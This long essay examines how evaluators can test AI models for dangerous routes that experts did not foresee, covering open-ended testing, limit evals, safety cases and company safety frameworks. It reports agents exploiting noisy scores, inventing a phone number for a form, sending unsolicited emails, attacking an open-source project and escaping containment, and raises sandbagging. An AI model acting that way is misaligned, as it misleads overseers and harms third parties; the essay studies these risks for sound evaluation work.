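These tests are strong evidence against the idea that current models can reliably invent new methods in any field, but they are very small, with one human innovation in the first and two questions in the second. Epoch AI's comparison is also demanding, since researchers published their method because it worked, and nobody knows how many expert teams would have found anything as good with 3,000 GPU-hours. A model that matched such a method 5% of the time would probably fail a test like this, but that success rate might be far too high if the goal were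 dangerous.

### Which results get reported?

Companies and researchers are more likely to announce a success than a failure. OpenAI deserves credit for saying that it tried 4,000 problems, because the 372 would otherwise have looked even more impressive. But Leech and colleagues note that it published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs. Outsiders can't tell whether the model made a promising start on the problems it failed to solve or no progress at all. Knowing this would help an evaluator interested in near misses.

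The choice of problems also matters. A list of the most-mentioned problems contains those that AI companies most want to solve, and the companies may use far more computing power on them than on obscure ones. The Riemann zeta result, for example, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

Some apparent discoveries aren't new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and a website tracks which have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and people had only just rediscovered or verified the solutions. A model that finds a forgotten proof has still found a route that many experts had missed, so an evaluator might want to count it even though the proof isn't new.

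Credit is hard to assign when people and models work together. Epoch AI calls a problem "solved by AI" only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It declined to count one recent solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. This rule avoids crediting models with human ideas, but it may leave out some ideas that came from models.

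Secrecy could bias the record in the opposite direction. An Axios report, summarized on AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, describes rumors that AI companies are holding back results in cryptography. Aaronson told Axios that he was "virtually certain" of it. These are only rumors, and AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption. But companies have reason to withhold a dangerous discovery, so the public record may be least complete on the dangerous capabilities that evaluators most need to know about.

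### What changes when trials are slow?

The success of AI in mathematics depends partly on cheap and reliable checking. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's ideas would work. If it tries *n* ideas, and each has the same independent chance, then:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method that experts missed, the chance of finding at least one is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 2% after 20. A model that works with a proof checker can easily make thousands of attempts, while a laboratory where each experiment takes weeks might make 20 in a year.

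An unreliable test makes good ideas even harder to find. If only one idea in 1,000 is good and the test wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones, about 50 bad ideas will pass along with the good one, and someone will have to test them all again. This may partly explain why the models did badly in Epoch AI's experiment. A training run gives a numerical score within hours or days, but the score is noisy, and both models exploited the noise when they could have been looking for a better idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion article to the study by Kirgis and colleagues, notes that earlier evaluations found agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

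Checking can be slow even in mathematical fields. Anyone could confirm the HAWK result by running a program against a weakened version of the scheme. Anthropic's second result, on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, could not be checked this way. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Following a false lead may take an attacker an afternoon in software but months in a laboratory.

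People also decide which ideas deserve a slow and expensive trial. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely it was to be true as on how novel it was. The preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, perhaps because failed experiments there are so expensive. If malicious users think the same way, they may ignore an unusual suggestion from a model even when it is right.

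Evaluators therefore have good reason to use a higher *r* for attacks on software, where a model can often test its ideas quickly, than for goals that require long physical experiments. The mathematical results don't show how much higher *r* should be, but they do make it risky to assume that no other method exists because experts have searched for years without finding one. Experts could have made the same argument about many of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

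## Should evaluators let models choose their own strategies?

If evaluators can't count on experts to have found every route to a goal, they can give a model the goal and see how it tries to get there. An outcome-based test does this and scores whether the model reached the goal, whatever steps it took. Open-ended testing also drops the fixed list of tasks, in the hope of finding abilities and behavior that nobody predicted. The two approaches overlap, but some objections apply to only one of them.

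### Testing without a script

The oldest method is to give the model to experts and let them explore. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways to do this. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether the model can help with steps they have planned in advance, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get. Experts can follow up a strange answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow, but the method still relies on human judgment about which answers are worth following up.

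*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes exploring what AI can do by giving an agent one long, messy job, often in a real setting. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score. In the first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, but the researchers blame it for only one of these, when it lost track of a login they had given it.

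The record also showed behavior that a pass/fail score would have missed. The agent invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms when it could have asked for a real one. While waiting for Apple's decision, it reorganized how it checked for news, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Nobody had suggested this change, so it is a small, harmless example of an unplanned route.

### When one model tests another

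Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, hand the exploring to a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
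2. It checks its proposal for errors, looks at how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to the closest tasks already in the archive.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, and the archive records a consistent success as an ability and a consistent failure as a weakness.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty check, at about 10 cents each. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks valid. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in sequence.

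The results depended heavily on which model invented the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented them for GPT-4o, 2,873 passed the check, and many were stranger than those GPT-4o had set for itself. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several models to invent tasks.

The method has so far covered only text tasks with a single question and answer. Its automatic scores were slightly too high and matched human scoring least closely on the hardest tasks, where a dangerous new ability would probably show up. The method also doesn't identify how an ability could lead to harm, so someone would still have to judge whether an unexpected ability mattered. Lu and colleagues recommend using it alongside existing safety tests.

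*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related method with a different aim. A model divides a field into capabilities and writes tasks for each. The system then estimates how scores vary across the field and tests the capabilities likely to be most informative. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that similar capabilities have similar scores, so it could easily miss an ability that scores on similar capabilities don't predict.

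### Limit evals

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, comes at the problem from the other end. He asks what the hardest useful test of a dangerous ability would be, if evaluators could run it in principle within a year or so. He calls these tests "limit evals". In biology, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. In cybersecurity, professionals of the kind who work for a moderately resourced state could use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on partners who had agreed to take part. (Karnofsky discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage to Anthropic's president.)

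A model that passed a limit eval might still be unable to cause the harm in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky therefore argues that developers should assume a strong possibility that it could. Limit evals also help evaluators design cheaper tests. If evaluators can argue that a skill is a prerequisite for passing the limit eval, they can test that skill alone and take a model's failure as reassuring.

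That shortcut brings back the original problem, because a skill that looks like a prerequisite may be necessary only on the planned route. Even the full biology test could have this weakness, because Karnofsky suggests approximating it with laboratory tasks for different parts of the work, especially the hardest, and human practice determines those parts. The trial with 153 novices had the same limitation.

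Karnofsky's threshold for AI research avoids the problem better. A model would cross it by doing all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or by leading "by any mechanism" to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress compared with 2022–2024. He includes the second condition because models might speed up research with abilities that complement human ones. Like a chess rating, this condition depends on results and needs no list of steps. But a company can measure an acceleration only after it has begun, which may be too late for a warning.

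### What companies promise and publish

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The full text of its safety chapter is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Under Measure 3.2, companies that sign must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Emergent properties are usually understood as ones that appear in a model without anyone aiming for them.

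The measure leaves companies a great deal of freedom, because it doesn't specify how much open-ended testing they must do, who should do it or what would count as a worrying result. An appendix does give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluation methods, which suggests that a token effort wouldn't be enough.

METR's templates for company frameworks differ greatly in what they promise about open-ended testing. The April 2025 version, based on a draft of the Code, has a section on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red-teaming. A company that adopted it would commit to looking for unanticipated abilities and new routes to harm, and to involving lay people as well as experts from universities, security research and civil society. The company would also include the results in its risk assessment and its report on the model. The August version, based on the final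 Code, covers the subject only in a line of its summary about integrating open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties".

Developers may rely more on open-ended tests as their fixed ones become less informative. Kapoor and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic reports that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Kapoor and colleagues argue that this forces developers to use less precise methods. But almost every published open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked something important, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help or public logs.

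The Code won't necessarily fill this gap for the public. Companies must send the EU's AI Office all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any run that materially affects their understanding of a risk. But they only have to publish a summary, with sensitive parts removed, and only if needed to assess or reduce the risk. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a company did excellent open-ended testing or very little.

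### How much can an open search lower the risk?

The main argument for letting models choose their own strategies is that they can find a route nobody has listed, as happened in AISI's Zero Energy range and cloud study.

An open-ended search for other routes can reduce risk more than a nearly perfect test of the planned route, even if the search misses many dangerous models. In the earlier worked example, 50 of the 810 models that failed the planned-route test could still reach the goal. Suppose an open-ended search of all 810 exposes half of those 50. That leaves 25 dangerous models among the remaining 785, so the risk that a model is dangerous after the search finds nothing is 3.2%. Improving the planned-route test from 95% to 99% detection lowered the risk only to 5.2%.

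In general, if the risk before the search is *R* and the search exposes a share *e* of the dangerous models:

risk after the search finds nothing = *R*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *Re*)

| Share of dangerous models the search exposes | Risk after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 0.7% |

Evaluators should therefore let models choose their own methods in at least some tests. But the table also shows why skeptics distrust a reassuring result. Nobody knows *e*, so a search that finds nothing could mean that the model is safe or that the searchers looked in the wrong places. A failure on a fixed task at least has a definite, if narrow, meaning.

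Evaluators can roughly estimate *e* by hiding known routes in a test system and counting how many the search finds. If it finds eight out of ten, it is probably good at finding routes of that kind. But people had to think of the hidden routes, so the search may do much worse on routes nobody has thought of.

Evaluators can also track how often a search finds something new. About 20% of the tasks that GPT-4o proposed still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search had not found all of the model's abilities. A search that has stopped finding anything new is more reassuring, although it may have stopped only because the searcher could not come up with more tasks.

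### Are the results repeatable?

Open-ended tests are hard to repeat, as Kapoor and colleagues concede about their own method. Evaluators run each test only a few times, so the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two agents. If the task involves the internet, a later agent may be able to look up what an earlier one had to work out. A single success also shows only that a result is possible, not how often it would happen.

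Companies that sign the EU Code must do open-ended testing, but they must also make their evaluations reproducible, so that other people who use the same inputs, code and conditions get consistent results. These requirements are in tension. For example, staff at the UK AI Security Institute initially tried to settle their methods before they received a model, and even drafted the sort of headline findings they expected. This protects well against wishful interpretation, but the staff couldn't plan for abilities they hadn't imagined.

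The best reply is that evaluators can leave the method open and keep everything else the same. AISI did this with Zero Energy, and anyone with the range could repeat the runs. For messier tests, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the agent's full logs, as they did for the App Store test. Other researchers can then check the analysis even if they can't reproduce the run.

Logs are only a partial solution. They can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things, and evaluators can't safely publish the log of a run that found a dangerous route. Fixed tests are still better for comparing models or tracking trends.

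### What does it cost?

The App Store test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues found that costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relationship to the difficulty of the task.

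Nobody could afford to run hundreds of tests at the upper end of that range for every model. But a company about to release a frontier model can easily afford a few, and a typical Zero Energy run cost only a few hundred dollars. Expert time is the harder constraint, because open-ended tasks often lack a simple pass mark and someone who knows the field has to judge the results.

The UK AI Security Institute planned to save that time by testing in stages. It would run quick automated tests first, then do more intensive work, including expert red-teaming, if the results were concerning or surprising. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but a model with an unusual ability that the automated tests don't measure would never reach the people most likely to notice it. The institute listed false negatives in the early stages as an open question. Evaluators could reduce the problem by reserving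 some expert time for models that raised no concern.

Costs are harder to cut in biology, where a trial like the one with novices takes months of laboratory time.

### Does the search create dangerous knowledge?

If a model successfully searches for an unknown route, evaluators may end up with a record of the route itself, whereas testing a known route gives them only a score. Someone could steal or leak that record, and staff who know the details may change jobs. Even if evaluators announce only that a route exists, other people will learn that it is worth looking for. Evaluators could end up doing difficult research that few malicious users would have managed themselves.

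Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. To judge how easily nuclear weapons might spread, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without classified information. The clearest result of such an experiment is a working design, which its sponsors would prefer not to exist.

One precaution is to use a harmless stand-in for the real goal. Evaluators can then learn whether the model can do something similarly difficult, without giving anyone a weapon if it succeeds. But a stand-in very close to the real goal may reveal much of the method, and evaluators learn little about the danger from a distant one. A harmless task may also lack the shortcut that makes the harmful one easier than experts believe.

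Evaluators can also restrict who learns the result, and first tell the people who can fix the problem. Karnofsky proposes this for attacks on consenting partners, who would learn how each attack succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple four weeks before they published, because agents might soon flood its store with apps. The UK AI Security Institute kept lists of the staff who could see each kind of information, and used code names for companies and tests. Under the EU Code, once a model is released, a company normally can't delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, but it may delay longer if publishing them would materially increase the risk.

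These measures work best when there is something to fix. A software company can repair a flaw and then publish it, as AISI did with its cloud platform. If a defense would take years to build, evaluators have to keep the finding secret until then, and meanwhile it is useful mainly for deciding whether to release the model. In that case they should stop as soon as they know enough to decide, without completing the method or writing it up in detail.

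Outsiders can't check secret findings, and a company could describe an embarrassing result as too dangerous to publish. A regulator with access to the full record can provide some of the missing scrutiny. Under the Code, the AI Office receives companies' unredacted reports unless national security law requires redactions, but that exception could cover some of the most worrying findings.

Evaluators should decide whether to search for AI routes that human methods miss based on who could use the answer. The case for searching is strongest when a company is about to release a model to millions of people, because one of them may find the route anyway, and when defenders could act on a warning. It is much weaker when the company doesn't plan to release the model and nobody has a defense to improve.

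### Can evaluators keep the agents contained?

An agent that can choose its own method may choose one that harms people, as Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July 2026 showed. Milder cases are more common. In AI Village, a project in which groups of agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The phone number the App Store agent invented came from a range reserved for fiction, so it bothered nobody. But the researchers, who checked on the agent every day, noticed the fake number only when they reviewed the logs later. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help against it, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the number.

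Evaluators can take the obvious precaution of sealing the test environment. Lu and colleagues ran all the code their models wrote in isolated containers without network access. But containment can fail, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, and a simulated network has few accidental weaknesses for a model to find. A sealed copy of a real system, like the one in AISI's cloud study, is a good compromise.

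Some goals can't be tested in isolation because they depend on how people respond. Testing whether an agent can get an app through Apple's review requires submitting one to Apple. Kapoor and colleagues limited the risk by choosing a harmless app and making the final decision to release it themselves. They also recommend that a second agent watch the first and flag anything odd during the test, since a review afterwards comes too late to prevent harm.

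Tight supervision may also make it obvious to a model that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent it was being tested from the start, reasoning that a success proves the ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. This holds for successes, but an agent that knows it is being tested could fail on purpose.

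## What can a release decision rest on?

Even a good open-ended search can miss a route, but a company still has to decide whether to release its model. Most developers have relied on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

### The inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote this argument out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then break it into narrower claims that test results can support. They also list reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

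The developer first lists risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, who belongs to a higher tier of attacker. The developer only has to test the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

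The argument could fail if the list of attacks leaves out a route the AI could take, or if the ranking by difficulty is wrong. People tend to judge how easy an attack is by what human attackers can do, but an AI could fail at attacks that people find easy and still manage one that they find hard.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. If the AI scores below the threshold on either set, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern. That is reasonable if the attack requires both skills. But someone who tricks an employee into giving up a password needs neither skill. The developer has to cover that method with another risk model, so the argument again depends on a complete list of risk models.

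The developer then runs the tests and must show that they brought out the AI's full ability. One way is to fine-tune the AI on examples of successful solutions. In a footnote, Goemans and colleagues point out that an AI might fail to learn from these examples but succeed with a strategy the evaluators hadn't thought of. An unexpected route can therefore invalidate the argument even when the list is complete and the tasks are well chosen.

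The argument supports its conclusion only if every claim is true. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of five claims: that the list is complete, the tasks are suitable, the test conditions are suitable, the elicitation was adequate and the results are accurate. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That leaves about a 23% chance that at least one is false, though the chance that the AI is dangerous could be much lower.

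Goemans and colleagues make some allowance for unknown attacks. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which don't. Developers may be unable to foresee novel attacks, so they have to show that they would notice one, revise the safety case and take the AI offline quickly if necessary.

A developer that tests for conventional attacks and watches for novel ones could still miss an attack, even though every attack is one or the other. An unplanned route may use familiar techniques that the developer left off its list. Such an attack counts as conventional, so the tests should have covered it, and a team watching for novel attacks might overlook it. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that harm might come faster than the response, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They call uncertainty about completeness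 "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

### What companies promise about untested routes

Anthropic once promised, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), to address this problem by making a "compelling case" that it had evaluated every threat model that posed substantial risk. If it couldn't show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

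In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI reviewed the policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored Anthropic 25% on how precisely it defined its risk modeling method. Anthropic had named the main parts of a threat model but hadn't explained how it would make the compelling case or identify bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether it had kept its promise.

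The reviewers gave all 12 companies low scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and every company scored between 0% and 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk. These scores cover only what the companies had written down, so a company with good but undocumented practices could have scored badly.

Anthropic has since dropped the promise. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it has to give its criteria for choosing which threat models to assess, analyze the remaining risk from each, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Outside review is mandatory only in some cases, such as when Anthropic has removed important information from a report on a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

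The new promise is weaker because Anthropic no longer has to argue that it has missed nothing, but it is easier to check because readers can see how the company chose its threat models and object to what it left out. Anthropic had already found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said such judgments were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

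GovAI and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about the policy rewrite that introduced these reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though it notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both have a point, because Anthropic had made a promise, even though it was hard to enforce.

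OpenAI doesn't promise a complete list of threat models either. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to treating test results as a lower limit on what a model might do in real use, and to leaving a safety margin. The framework says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI announced such a case in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), saying it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

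Google's 2026 framework covers only foreseeable paths to severe harm, and its alert thresholds add a margin only for the abilities Google has chosen to track. Stelling and colleagues reviewed an earlier version and criticized Google DeepMind for relying on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### Declare the assumptions or stop

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to enforce a stricter rule than Anthropic's old promise. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend each one, leaving out anything that might alert attackers to a new method. Independent experts would review the defense. If it was missing or inadequate, the developer would have to stop development and, in some cases, deployment. Developers could still run evaluations to learn about a model, but couldn't use the results to argue that it was safe.

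In principle, this covers every route, because one of the assumptions is that the threat modeling is complete. Someone must defend that assumption, and critics can challenge it, although this doesn't itself find the missing routes. For example, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case could challenge its premise about stealth because the company had written it down.

Strict enforcement would probably halt work on the most advanced systems, because several of the assumptions are so hard to justify for an AI acting on its own. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would normally have responded to a similar failure with stronger safeguards. A halt makes sense if the possible harm is catastrophic and no available safeguard would contain it, but it is hard to justify for lesser harms when other protections would work.

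### How big should a safety margin be?

Companies that sign the EU Code must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards as needed and reassess the risk.

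The measure doesn't include a number, and Anthropic's experience suggests that one would be hard to justify. Its original policy included a sixfold buffer to leave room for a model to improve between tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that, in one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer.

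Adding a safety margin to a test score does little to reduce the risk from unplanned routes. If a company lowers its danger threshold from 50% to 30%, it will catch more models that can nearly complete the planned route. In the earlier worked example, this would have much the same effect as better detection, which lowered the remaining risk only slightly. The margin helps more if models that are good at the planned route also tend to be good at other routes.

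A company could instead allow for missed routes directly, based on its record. Suppose it looks back at *n* comparable releases and finds that its tests never missed a dangerous route. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate consistent with that record is:

highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Past releases with no missed route | Highest miss rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
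| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even after 20 releases without a known miss, the company couldn't rule out a 14% chance of missing a route next time. The calculation also assumes that someone would have discovered any earlier misses and that new models resemble old ones, and both assumptions are doubtful. Margins have a relatively small downside, mainly that companies apply safeguards too early, but no company has enough data to set one for a rare catastrophe.

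### Safeguards that work whatever the route

A company can also limit who uses a model. The Code suggests starting with vetted users, widening access gradually, and not making the weights public at first. These limits help against unknown routes because fewer people can look for one. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a dangerous route and use it. A release to a million people would reach about ten such users, while a release to 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of reaching at least one. Vetting could lower that chance further.

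Checks at a physical step offer similar protection. A supplier can screen DNA orders regardless of how customers arrived at their designs, provided its software recognizes unfamiliar designs. The repaired tools do this much better than before. OpenAI notes that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialized equipment, however good the instructions are.

This protection works only if every route includes that step, but the claim that a physical step is required is much easier to defend than the claim that experts have thought of every route. Software attacks often have no equivalent step, so limits on access matter more there.

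Some safeguards depend on the route more than they appear to. A filter has to recognize a dangerous request to block it, and its designers can overlook a route just as the designers of a test can. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to protect against "the most likely vectors", so a request involving an unlikely route might get through.

Limits on access may also force legitimate researchers and defenders to wait or prove who they are, and the limits stop working if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. Restrictions on customers also don't prevent harm by an AI acting on its own inside the company. To address that risk, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior.

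### Learning about new routes after release

Monitoring can reveal routes that the tests missed. Under the Code, companies must keep gathering evidence after release, for example from user reports, rewards for finding flaws, known malware and public forums. They must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also consider incidents and near misses when they next identify risks.

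Before release, companies must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. These descriptions could be especially useful if they name outcomes instead of methods. A company might write that its case fails if a novice uses the model to break into a well-defended network by any means. Such a break-in would then trigger a review even if the company had not anticipated the route.

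New information helps only if the company changes its tests. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for committing to update its risk models with what red-teamers discovered. A company that records a surprising attack but doesn't add it to the list of routes it tests will have the same gap when it tests its next model.

The main drawback of monitoring is that people may get hurt before the company learns anything. It therefore works best for harms that start small and are easy to see and reverse, as many cyberattacks are. It is a poor defense against a pathogen, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. It is also weak for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see most of how they are used or take every copy offline. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may therefore need more foresight.

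### Would allowing for unknown routes block every release?

No evidence can prove that a list of routes is complete, so a critic can always ask for one more test or a larger margin. A developer that delays release because an unknown route might exist may therefore have to delay forever. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument could be right even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it.

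However, failing to rule out a danger doesn't have to block a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can deploy a model that has crossed a threshold if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Caution then usually means an extra safeguard or a slower release. The Code also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and companies needn't repeat earlier assessments that still apply.

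A more basic difficulty is that companies rarely say how much risk they would accept, and without such a limit nobody can say when a company has tested enough. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expressed its limit as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI's 2026 framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but doesn't give an acceptable probability for them.

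Suppose a company would accept a 1% chance of a particular harm. It estimates the risk from known routes at 0.2%, and its experts put the risk from unknown routes at 0.1% to 0.5%. The total is at most 0.7%, so the company can stop testing and release the model. If the top of the experts' range were 3% instead, it could restrict access until it had better evidence or stronger safeguards. The estimates would be rough, but people could debate them and eventually reach a decision.

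Barnett and Thiergart would probably reject such rough estimates for the most dangerous systems, even if that blocked every such system for now. The objection is therefore strong against their proposal, but much weaker against margins, access limits and monitoring, which a company can adjust to the size of the risk.

A company can also set a stopping point by asking how much danger a model adds to what other models already make possible. This avoids blocking a release that would change little. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risks against their competitors', standards could fall across the industry. When such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic now requires approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.
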